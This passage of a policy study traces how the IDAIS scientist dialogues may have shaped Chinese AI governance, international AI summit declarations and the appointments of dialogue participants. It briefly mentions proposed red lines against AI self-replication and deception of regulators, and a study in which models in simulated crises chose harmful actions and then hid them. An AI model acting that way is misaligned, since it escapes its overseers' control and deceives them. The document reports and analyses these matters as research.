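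The founding document calls for scientific consensus on 风险和红线 ("risks and red lines") and for early warning about AI that might threaten human existence. One sentence is much closer to the IDAIS Beijing statement, which says registration should give governments a view of the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". In that sentence, the Association wants the international community to understand the most advanced AI systems and to have 遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段, literally "the means to stem the distribution and operation of dangerous models".

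The two sentences make the same unusual pair of demands in the same order and end with almost the same phrase. The Association's Chinese version is closer to the Beijing statement than its English version, which refers to curbing "proliferation". Two groups working independently would be unlikely to produce such similar sentences, so a drafter very probably had the IDAIS text, or a translation of it, at hand.

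It is much less clear what this shows about the Chinese government. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, who lead the two institutes that hosted the launch, had both signed the Beijing statement, and they could have reused their own words without persuading any officials. The drafters also changed the sentence's meaning. The IDAIS scientists wanted each government to register its own developers, while the Association drops registration and makes a vaguer request of the international community.

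Singer and colleagues trace the Association to "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected people who push an idea until the government adopts it. In their account, a few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. International statements and the invitation to the Bletchley summit then gave the subject credibility in China. The institutes that the British and American governments announced at the summit gave the group a model.

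The next steps took over a year. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. In the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding for the role, and some put up websites. In September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to the Association's Chinese name. The government settled on a network of existing institutions, which meant it did not have to choose one group over the others.

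The study concludes that Beijing's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The facts about the Association fit this conclusion well. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It did not test models, although some of its members do. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The researchers later reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, had confirmed the government's support.

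Even if the Association is weak, Beijing may take the risks seriously but prefer to handle them through TC260 and the ministries, which can write binding rules, and use the Association to deal with foreigners. The same study argues that the April 2025 Politburo session lends credibility to the group's mission and that its members may be influencing the leadership's thinking. The argument for influence rests on similar language and timing.

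### Research at home, examples abroad and a seat at the table

Chinese officials could learn about AI risk from researchers in China. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI systems in the half-year before May 2024, and identified 11 research groups behind a substantial part of them. In December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting, the National Natural Science Foundation called for projects on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on evaluating models. This domestic work explains the technical parts of the TC260 framework at least as well as IDAIS does, but not the Association's sentence about dangerous models, which is about governance and closely resembles one in the Beijing statement.

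Foreign safety institutes are the strongest rival to the dialogues as an explanation for the Association, which took its declared identity and much of its programme from them. The founding document mentions the evaluation, research and standard setting that such institutes do elsewhere, and Singer and colleagues point out that these match the British institute's original functions. When Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the Association, published tests of dangerous capabilities in July 2025, it also used software from the British institute, which makes it harder to credit a dialogue with those tests.

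Diplomacy explains the timing of China's institute. China was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of safety institutes. The network had ten members when it first met in San Francisco that November, and DigiChina describes China as conspicuously absent, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. Nobody outside knows whether the organisers kept China out or Beijing was slow. Countries without an institute had no formal place in the network, and less than three months after the meeting China had an institute. Planning must have begun before the meeting, though, since the institute's name was on Zeng's slide in September.

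Comparing China with other countries helps show what the dialogues might have contributed. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so China's design has an obvious precedent. But when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control. The founding document of China's institute, a month later, included risks to human existence. A wish to take part in international AI safety discussions does not explain this, because by then a country could take part without mentioning such risks.

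The people involved probably explain the difference. Yao, Xue and Zeng had all warned publicly about extreme risks, and they helped to build the Association. It is unclear how much of their concern came from the dialogues. Yao was an IDAIS convener from the start, so he presumably was already concerned when he joined. The dialogues may still have given the group more standing in China and a shared language, and the founding document is evidence of the shared language.

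The government's overall priorities suggest a limit to the dialogues' influence. In August 2025 the State Council's opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guiding principles include 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), as they have since 2017. The scientists' most expensive request, a third of research spending, has no counterpart in any published Chinese government budget.

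### What closed drafting hides

Most of these texts appeared only in final form. The Party's drafting group for the Third Plenum decision started work in late 2023, before the Beijing meeting, and circulated its drafts internally. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the group added the phrase on AI supervision before or after that meeting.

The ministry said the 2021 norms went through research, concentrated drafting and a round of comments, but it did not publish the comments or say who sent them. Singer and colleagues describe academics, who often have access to senior leaders as advisers, as main channels for policy ideas in China. Xue could have sent the State Council a memo on the red lines in April 2024, and officials could equally have told the Chinese delegates that February what the government would tolerate in a joint statement. In either case, outsiders would see the same signatures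 and the same polite reception.

One written trace of the dialogues has surfaced in a journal under a government cybersecurity body, which ran four commentaries by experts from different institutions after TC260 published its 2024 framework. Those from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from the Venice meeting of IDAIS. According to Concordia AI, the citations show that international exchanges inform Chinese views even among people who do not take part in them.

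That is a fair reading for these experts, and it is rare to have it in writing. But they were explaining a framework that already existed. The framework came out one day after the Venice statement, so a citation to Venice cannot show where the drafters got their ideas. The citation is better evidence about later standards, if these or similar experts work on them.

Outsiders can follow standards better than any other part of Chinese policy, because the committees publish drafts for comment. The 2023 generative AI regulation also had a public draft, and the final version left more room for development. Comparing versions shows when a change was made but not who was behind it, which is still more than outsiders can learn from the Party's documents.

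TC260's draft list of January 2025 proposes a guide to building safety guardrails against loss of control. The guide would probably cover self-copying and power seeking whether or not its drafters had read the dialogue statements, since both are now common subjects in Chinese and foreign research. Deception is becoming a common subject too. In March 2025, researchers linked to Yao's institutes reported that language models in simulated crises often chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them. The Beijing statement defines deception more narrowly, as a system's ability to mislead regulators about the other four red lines. If a published draft lacked that definition and the final standard included it, the comments TC260 received in between would be the place to look for the scientists' influence.

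## Dialogue proposals in the texts of the AI summits

Chinese ministries write their AI documents in private, but dozens of governments must agree on an international summit text, so more people see the drafts and some leak. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and all four ended with a non-binding text. The IDAIS scientists met before each summit and told governments what they wanted, so an analyst can compare their requests with the final texts.

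| Dialogue ended | Summit | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 20 October 2023 | Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | 12 |
| Beijing, 11 March 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 71 |
| Venice, 8 September 2024 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 155 |
| Shanghai, 25 July 2025 | New Delhi, 19 February 2026 | 209 |

Ideas take time to reach the people who write a summit text, so if the scientists' statements had much influence, their requests should appear more often in the later texts than in the Bletchley text.

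### How governments agree on a summit text

Officials of the host government usually write a first draft of the summit text and send it to the governments they have invited. Their ministries propose edits, and the host revises the draft until enough governments accept the wording. By the time the leaders arrive, there is rarely much left to settle except who will endorse it.

The New Delhi summit has left the best public record, because the EU follows a set procedure before the European Commission may endorse a non-binding text on its behalf. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, records that a working party of member states was due on 22 January to take up the Commission's plan to join talks on the declaration. On 10 February the working party received a revised draft, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration*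 (2026). The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows that the text went out again on 13 February, this time for endorsement. The leaders met on 19 February.

The final version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) matches the draft of 10 February almost word for word. It corrects the English ("complimentarily" became "complementarity") and fills in the list of endorsing countries. Nothing scientists said in the last nine days could have affected the wording. Even proposals made in January may have come too late, because officials may already have been revising a draft by then.

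Governments can still endorse a summit declaration after its text is settled. The New Delhi Declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than expected, with the support of 88 countries and organisations, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92. The delay probably concerned endorsements, as the text had hardly changed.

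An idea gets into a summit text if the host puts it in the first draft or a government proposes it as an amendment. Scientists therefore need to reach the host's officials or a government's delegation weeks or months ahead.

If the British had worked to the Indian timetable, they would have settled the Bletchley text by 23 October 2023, three days after the Ditchley meeting ended and eight days before the scientists published their statement. The British may have had a looser timetable, since they had to satisfy 28 countries instead of 90. The scientists could also have briefed officials privately through their contacts. Sana Khareghani, who signed the Ditchley statement, had run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A briefing that late could have changed a phrase, though hardly the design of the text.

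### Ditchley and Bletchley

Governments and companies had addressed many of the same issues before the Ditchley meeting. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and especially for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. In September the British government published its objectives for the summit, followed by an introduction that limited the summit to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems, which people would want aligned with their values and intentions.

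The next table compares the Ditchley statement, as CHAI published it, with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| What the scientists wrote at Ditchley | Nearest clause at Bletchley | Something similar before Ditchley |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors may misuse frontier AI, perhaps to build weapons of mass destruction | Risks from "intentional misuse", with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | White House company commitments; British introduction |
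| Future systems may escape human control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | British introduction |
| Developers should satisfy regulators that their systems are safe | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | White House company commitments, for testing |
| The world needs a network of safety research and governance institutions | An "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | British objectives, for joint research |
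| States should register models above a capability threshold | None | China's rules on filing algorithms, 2022 |
| Independent auditors should check developers | None | White House company commitments, for outside testing |
| A system that crosses a red line should be shut down at once | None | The EU's proposed bans on some uses of AI, 2021 |
| Developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety | None | OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to a safety project, July 2023 |

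Measured by preference attainment, the scientists got four of their eight requests, or 50%. The host or the American companies had already put forward all four. The scientists got none of the four requests that would have placed new burdens on governments or developers. The declaration's warning is also weaker than theirs. At Ditchley the scientists wrote of an "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the governments went no further than "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

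The Bletchley Declaration borrows its definition of frontier models, those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", from drafters in the UK government. The same eleven words are in the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a discussion paper from the week before. The declaration and the Ditchley statement share no run of words that long.

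The research network is the closest match with Ditchley. In November 2024 nine governments and the European Commission founded a network of public AI safety institutes, which was not quite what the scientists had described. In the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members trace the network to a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The institutes themselves go back to a speech on 26 October 2023, in which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a British one. He gave the speech after the Ditchley meeting but before the scientists published their statement from it, and the British government had been building the team behind the institute since the spring.

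In the Venice statement, as IDAIS published it, the scientists also credited the summits rather than themselves, writing that states had set up the institutes "thanks to these summits". This is better evidence than one organiser's praise for another, because the scientists had good reason to claim the credit themselves.

In his summary, the summit's chair also named some of the groups Britain had listened to. According to the UK government, he mentioned conversations that the Royal Society, techUK, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute had hosted beforehand. These four are only examples, so Ditchley's absence is weak evidence that Britain did not listen to it.

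On the second day, a smaller group went further than the declaration. Ten countries, the EU and about ten AI companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This was the closest Bletchley came to the scientists' demand that developers satisfy regulators first. It did not require companies to wait for a regulator's approval, and China was not part of it.

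### Beijing and Seoul

The Beijing meeting took place ten weeks before the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024, so the timing does not rule out influence. The summit produced three main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

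The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless reduced. If they could not keep the risks below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. These thresholds resemble the red lines that the IDAIS scientists had agreed on in Beijing, but each company would set its own, and no state would enforce them.

The idea came more directly from company policies, which the commitments generalise. In September 2023, a month before the Ditchley meeting, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy that tied safety measures to levels of capability. In October the British government put "responsible capability scaling" first in a list of good practices for developers, and Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before the Seoul summit. In the Venice statement of September 2024, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds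 and described them as building on voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies". On thresholds, the companies therefore influenced the scientists at least as much as the reverse.

The Beijing meeting may have affected who signed in Seoul. The only Chinese company among the sixteen was Zhipu AI, whose founder had signed the red lines in March. But ByteDance's head of research had also signed them, and ByteDance did not sign in Seoul.

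The ministerial statement is more promising as evidence of influence. The ministers listed capabilities that could pose severe risks, and three of the subjects are also on the Beijing list: help with chemical or biological weapons, deception, and self-replication. The wording on replication is also close. The IDAIS scientists wrote in Beijing that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ministers wrote of replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission".

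Both groups could have drawn on the same earlier work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, listed dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation. Its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Jade Leung, who later took a senior post at the British AI Safety Institute. The British government co-hosted the Seoul summit. A common source would explain the shared subjects better than the four shared words.

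Suppose, for illustration, that the drafters would have written "without explicit human approval" with probability 0.10 if they had the Beijing statement in front of them and 0.03 if they did not. An analyst who initially thought there was a 20% chance that they had it would raise that estimate to about 45% after seeing the phrase. If the phrase was already common among people who test models, the second probability might be 0.06, and the estimate would rise only to about 29%. Of all the summit clauses, this one is the best candidate for influence, but the shared wording may still be a coincidence.

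Even if the drafters did copy the phrase, they used it to describe a risk, whereas the scientists had used it to propose a prohibition. China, where the scientists had presented the red lines to senior officials, did not endorse the ministers' statement.

The ministers made one promise that could have led to something like red lines. They agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals due by the next summit, in Paris.

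### What Paris left out

The scientists had more than five months between their Venice meeting and the Paris summit, and the Venice statement is the most detailed that they had written. They asked states for three things:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National authorities would register models, report incidents and agree on contingency plans, and an international body would bring them together. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance.
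- **Safety assurance.** Developers of models above the early-warning thresholds would submit a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
- **Verification research.** Governments and philanthropists would pay for research into ways of checking what developers, and perhaps other states, claim about their systems. The money would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

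The Paris statement contains none of the scientists' three requests. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They pledged to keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity. They did not follow up on their ministers' promise in Seoul to work on thresholds.

The drafters did propose new institutions, but for other subjects. The version circulated by the Council of the EU refers to an observatory of AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and to a network of observatories on AI and work. It also records that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time. France organised the summit around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, and the statement reflects those interests, much as the Bletchley Declaration reflected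 Britain's.

In Venice, the scientists had asked states to keep holding summits, which the host wanted anyway, and India took on the next one.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American government published no detailed explanation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. He also warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. A British spokesperson said Britain declined because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security.

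The text contained none of the scientists' proposals, so neither government was refusing them. The British complaint overlaps slightly with the scientists' concerns, since attacks with AI-designed weapons are a matter of national security. But the American position shows why a drafter who wanted all the big powers to sign had no reason to add mandatory audits. The scientists had asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI, and Vance's speech left little room for that.

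The failure in Paris counts against the general claim that the dialogues shape summit texts. Suppose a text drafted over five months had a 30% chance of including none of three major requests if the dialogues had real influence on drafters, and an 80% chance if they had very little. A 20% prior probability of real influence would then fall to about 9%. The 80% figure could be higher, because most requests to most summits fail.

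In Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before or during it. An analyst who read only the Paris statement would miss this. However, the companies were keeping a promise that governments had asked them to make in 2024, so the frameworks are weak evidence that anyone had read the Venice statement.

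### Shanghai and New Delhi

According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the scientists had previously treated the worst dangers as largely in the future, but when they met in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They asked for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's summary is an insider's account, since its chief executive signed the statement.

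The governments that met in New Delhi seven months later took up none of this. The section of their declaration on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures and suitable policy frameworks. The declaration takes note of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text, and "voluntary" appears ten times.

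One sentence in the 2026 summit text seems to be adapted from the 2023 Bletchley text. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the Indian drafters started from the older sentence, as the wording suggests, they replaced the risks with "security aspects" and removed the urgency. Summit drafters work with the previous texts in front of them, so an earlier summit has an advantage over any outside statement in influencing the wording.

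The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one from Paris. The change makes sense for the United States, since the New Delhi text leaves everything to voluntary measures and national sovereignty. Britain's change is harder to reconcile with its 2025 explanation, because the text offers less on global governance and national security than a British official might have wanted.

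The companies' promises shifted in the same direction. In Seoul they agreed to set limits on dangerous models. In New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), their first voluntary commitment was about sharing data on how people use AI, to help policymakers understand its effects on jobs and productivity.

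The scientists may have spoken to the wrong governments. According to FAR AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they presented the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The policymakers who heard the Venice statement remain unnamed, so outsiders don't know whether any of them worked on the Paris text. There is no public sign that the scientists briefed the Indian drafters.

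A Chinese text came much closer to what the scientists wanted. On 26 July 2025, the day after their Shanghai meeting ended, the World AI Conference in the same city released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It included risk assessments, emergency response, sharing of threat information, and platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The scientists had asked for mutual recognition of safety frameworks at their Venice meeting ten months earlier. The Shanghai meeting came too late to have shaped the plan. Testing and emergency response were already official Chinese policy, and the conference, not the central government, issued the document.

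The scientists asked for broadly the same things at all four summits, while the texts went from a declaration about frontier risks to one that never uses the word "risk". These requests therefore cannot explain the change. The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington can, and both made the later summits less receptive to the scientists. The dialogues might have slightly raised attention to safety at every summit, but a small, steady effect would not show in a comparison of four texts.

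### Where five proposals came from

The table lists each proposal's first appearance in an IDAIS statement and in a summit text, along with an earlier source that is neither.

| Proposal | Date in a dialogue | Date in an official text | Earlier source elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | October 2023, for registration; September 2024, as early warnings | May 2024, Seoul | Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | Came mainly from the companies |
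| Safety testing | October 2023, Ditchley | November 2023, Bletchley | White House company commitments, July 2023 | Already under way; proof to regulators not adopted |
| State registration of models | October 2023, Ditchley | None | China's rules on filing algorithms, 2022 | Not adopted at any summit |
| Share of research funding for safety | October 2023, Ditchley | None | OpenAI's pledge of computing power, July 2023 | Not adopted at any summit |
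| Red lines | October 2023, Ditchley; March 2024, the five Beijing lines | May 2024, Seoul, as risks only | The EU's proposed bans, 2021; Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Not adopted as bans; the wording at Seoul may show influence |

Individual governments have gone further than the summits on registration. On 30 October 2023, the day before the Ditchley statement came out, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. His staff had been writing it for months. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

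The funding share would have been the easiest proposal to trace, because a third is such a specific number. Had it appeared in a summit text, it would almost certainly have come from this circle of scientists, though perhaps not from the dialogue. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others published on 24 October 2023, asked for the same share. By Venice, the scientists no longer insisted on a third and asked for "a significant fraction". They may have learned from officials that a third had no chance of being accepted, in which case governments influenced the dialogue, the reverse of what organisers describe.

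### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that Bengio chairs. In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak proposed a panel of international experts to write a report on the state of AI science. He took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. At Bletchley the governments resolved to provide "the best science available for policy making", and on the second day the British government announced that Bengio would lead the work.

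Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, so the idea did not come from IDAIS. In October 2023 the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt also publicly called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Ditchley statement contains no call for a scientific review.

The report could still pass on the dialogues' ideas, since several IDAIS signatories, among them Yao, Zhang and Russell, have advised on it. But it summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so IDAIS proposals such as registration, audits and spending a third of research budgets on safety are outside its scope. It treats the subjects it does share with IDAIS, such as loss of control and deception, as more uncertain. The interim report of May 2024 showed that experts disagreed about the biggest risks, according to Computer Weekly, whereas an IDAIS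 statement records only what its signatories agree on. The advisers also included sceptics such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

The Beijing definition of deception is unusually narrow and tied to the other red lines, so it can help trace the influence of IDAIS on the report. A chapter that used this definition would have drawn on the dialogue or on a member of both groups. Discussion of thresholds or safety cases would not be evidence of this influence, since companies and the British institute already worked with both.

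The report also comes out too late for its published findings to influence the summit texts. The interim version was published on 17 May 2024, four days before Seoul. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, twelve days before Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, by which time the EU's member states had been discussing the New Delhi declaration for almost two weeks. Officials see more than the public does, because the governments' nominees comment on drafts. If a finding reached a summit text that way, the evidence would be in those comments and in the host's successive drafts of the summit text.

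## Dialogue participants in official and advisory posts

A scientist who hears a proposal at a dialogue and later takes a public post can act on it without writing a memo, so comparing texts would not reveal where the idea came from. Appointments are also easier to check than private conversations, because governments announce them and usually date them.

Founders Pledge, which funds dialogues, argues that they can build talent pools for governments, since few people understand both AI and US-China relations. It also cites Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran unofficial meetings between Israelis and Palestinians before the Oslo Accords. Kelman thought such meetings could prepare people who might later negotiate officially.

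Founders Pledge also retells a Cold War example from the historian Niall Ferguson. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and in 1966 he began to notice that Soviet attitudes towards China had soured. The next year, on a visit to Prague that came about through Pugwash, he met Antonín Šnejdárek, who had ties to Pugwash and Czech intelligence. Šnejdárek told him that Moscow worried about a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. Kissinger became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, and the United States later improved relations with China.

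Founders Pledge does not claim that Pugwash was decisive. Kissinger might have reached the same policy from his knowledge of Europe's balance-of-power history. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, so any national security adviser might have seen the opening. Nixon also had reasons to hire Kissinger other than what Kissinger had learned in Prague.

### Which came first, the post or the dialogue

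Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings, learned something, and then took office and acted. Had he joined Pugwash only after leaving the White House, the meetings could not have influenced what he did in office. Attending before acting is therefore a hoop test, a necessary but not sufficient condition for showing influence. Many participants fail it because dialogues recruit former officials, who bring a government's knowledge to the dialogue.

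When a participant acted matters more than when they were appointed, because an adviser who has worked with ministers for ten years can still pick up an idea at a dialogue and put it in a memo a month later.

| Person | Dialogue role | Official or advisory post | Which came first | Documented act in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Brookings–Tsinghua, from 2019; IDAIS, 2024 and 2025 | Chinese vice foreign minister, before 2019 | Post | None known on AI |
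| Colin Kahl | Head of the US delegation, Brookings–Tsinghua, from about 2023 | US under secretary of defense for policy, Biden administration | Post | His department committed to human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 |
| R. David Edelman | Brookings–Tsinghua, from 2019 | US official on technology and foreign policy | Post | Years of work in a UN expert group on cybersecurity |
| Ryan Hass | Brookings–Tsinghua, from 2019 | US official on China policy | Post | In effect ran an earlier US state visit by Xi |
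| Xue Lan | IDAIS, 2024 and 2025 | Outside adviser to China's State Council; chair of a government expert committee | Post, then both at once | The committee's 2021 norms on human control of AI |
| Wei Kai | IDAIS, July 2025 | Director at a Chinese government think tank | Held the post when he signed | The industry alliance he helps to run gathered company safety pledges, December 2024 |
| Kwok-Yan Lam | IDAIS, March and September 2024 | Executive director, Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Both at once | None known that reflects IDAIS |
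| Zeng Yi | IDAIS, from October 2023 | UN advisory body on AI, 2023–2024 | Too close to tell | The body's 2024 report proposed a scientific panel |
| Andrew Yao | Convened IDAIS, October 2023 | Adviser to the International AI Safety Report; a leader of China's counterpart to the safety institutes, 2025 | Dialogue, though he had government contacts before | A founding document that reuses IDAIS wording, February 2025 |
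| Yoshua Bengio | Convened IDAIS, October 2023 | Chair, International AI Safety Report, November 2023; co-chair, UN scientific panel, March 2026 | Dialogue | Three Safety Reports; the UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Chris Meserole | Helped to start Brookings–Tsinghua, 2019 | Steering committee, Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Dialogue | Helped to oversee a report on research priorities |

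These dates are easy to get wrong because organisers update their websites. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reprints the list of people who signed at Ditchley in October 2023 and describes Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report, which governments did not commission until the Bletchley summit that November. The press release that CHAI issued at the time gives only his university and laboratory posts and his Turing Award. An analyst who relied on the IDAIS list would wrongly conclude that Bengio already chaired the report when he came to the dialogue. Similarly, Karine Perset has no title in the 2023 release, but the IDAIS list identifies her as acting head of the OECD's AI division.

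### Officials who joined after leaving office

Fu Ying, Kahl, Edelman and Hass all served their governments before they joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In January 2025 Kahl said he had headed the American delegation "for the past couple of years", according to the Brookings transcript. The Pentagon committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, while he ran its policy office, so his career can't show that the dialogue gave Washington this principle. His experience may have helped on the Chinese side, though, because scholars in Beijing could hear American policy explained by someone who had recently worked on it and judge how seriously the Pentagon took it.

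Former officials can also take ideas back to people they used to work with. Founders Pledge quotes a former official from the US–China talks on AI and biology, who told DefenseScoop that good Track II dialogues reach governments when participants talk to their old colleagues and "debrief over a beer". This account is plausible, but such conversations would leave no record.

The value of participants' personal contacts depends on who is still in government. Most of Kahl's fellow Biden appointees lost their jobs ten days after the January 2025 webinar, so his contacts were probably more useful before the Lima statement than before the official talks of 2026. The other former officials may have kept more contacts among career civil servants, but they also faced doubts about Track II. In the 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass said he had heard such doubts both in government and after he left, and Edelman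 replied that he had "been there".

Some of these people may return to office. Founders Pledge compares dialogues to a shadow cabinet, in which former political appointees keep working on a subject until their party wins again. If Kahl returned to the Pentagon, analysts could compare his positions on AI with those on record from his first period in office. But any change could also come from his reading, his teaching at Stanford or developments in the technology. Founders Pledge adds that some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal and recommends including more people from the right. Otherwise, participants would return to the American government mainly when Democrats win.

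### Advisers who held both roles at once

Xue Lan advised the Chinese government long before IDAIS existed. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) calls him an important external adviser to the State Council and says that he, Yao and Fu Ying already had strong government connections when they helped to build China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Two and a half years before he signed the Beijing red lines, the committee he chaired wrote that AI must stay under human control. His access to officials is therefore not evidence of what IDAIS achieved. He could have used that access after March 2024 to persuade officials of ideas from the dialogue, but there is no public record of his doing so.

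Wei Kai might be a more direct channel than a professor, who has to persuade someone else to use an idea. When he signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, he was a director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. He also chaired a working group in the industry alliance that writes safety pledges and had collected them from 17 Chinese companies the previous December. His colleague Hu Naying, who chairs one of the alliance's governance groups, also signed the statement.

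The first pledge came before their signatures, so they could not have influenced it by signing. Companies renewed it in the same month as the Shanghai meeting, which left almost no time for changes. The Shanghai statement called for monitoring models before and after release, and for red lines that an international body could help verify. A later Chinese pledge that included internationally verified red lines would be worth investigating, since company pledges rarely invite foreign verification. Monitoring alone would be weak evidence of influence, because companies elsewhere already do it.

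Other signatories have held similar double roles:

- Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice. He is the clearest example of an institute head whose attendance is on record.
- Sebastian Hallensleben signed in Venice. He chaired the joint committee of the European standards bodies that drafts technical standards for AI.

Hallensleben's case would be relatively easy to test. Standards committees keep successive drafts and minutes, so a researcher could compare the European committee's documents from before and after September 2024.

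In Singapore, the government brings the scientists in directly. Lee Wan Sie of the country's media and technology regulator sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus with Bengio, Yao, Xue and Russell, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. At least eight members of that committee had signed an IDAIS statement. Officials can therefore ask these scientists for their views directly, and it would be very hard to tell whether a given sentence in a policy document came from those exchanges or from a dialogue in Venice.

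### Participants appointed later

Only four people in the table fit the pattern of attending a dialogue and then getting a post, and two of them fit it poorly.

Meserole helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, left to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and later joined the Singapore committee. This sequence is consistent with the dialogue influencing the committee. But the dialogue concerned military AI and the committee dealt with AI safety research, so it is hard to name an idea he would have carried from one to the other.

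Zeng Yi signed the Ditchley statement in October 2023 and served on an AI advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened the same year. CHAI's release does not mention the UN post, so he may have received it shortly afterwards. However, the UN would have been choosing members well before Ditchley, so the meeting is very unlikely to have influenced its choice. The body's final report in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Ditchley scientists had asked for a much vaguer "international coordination process", and governments had discussed a scientific panel since 2018.

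Yao's case is better evidence that the dialogue influenced what a participant did than that it helped him gain a post. He led one of the institutes that launched China's counterpart to the safety institutes, and the counterpart's founding document contains a sentence almost certainly adapted from the Beijing red lines. He had the standing to help launch it before IDAIS began, but the wording of that sentence seems to have come from the dialogue.

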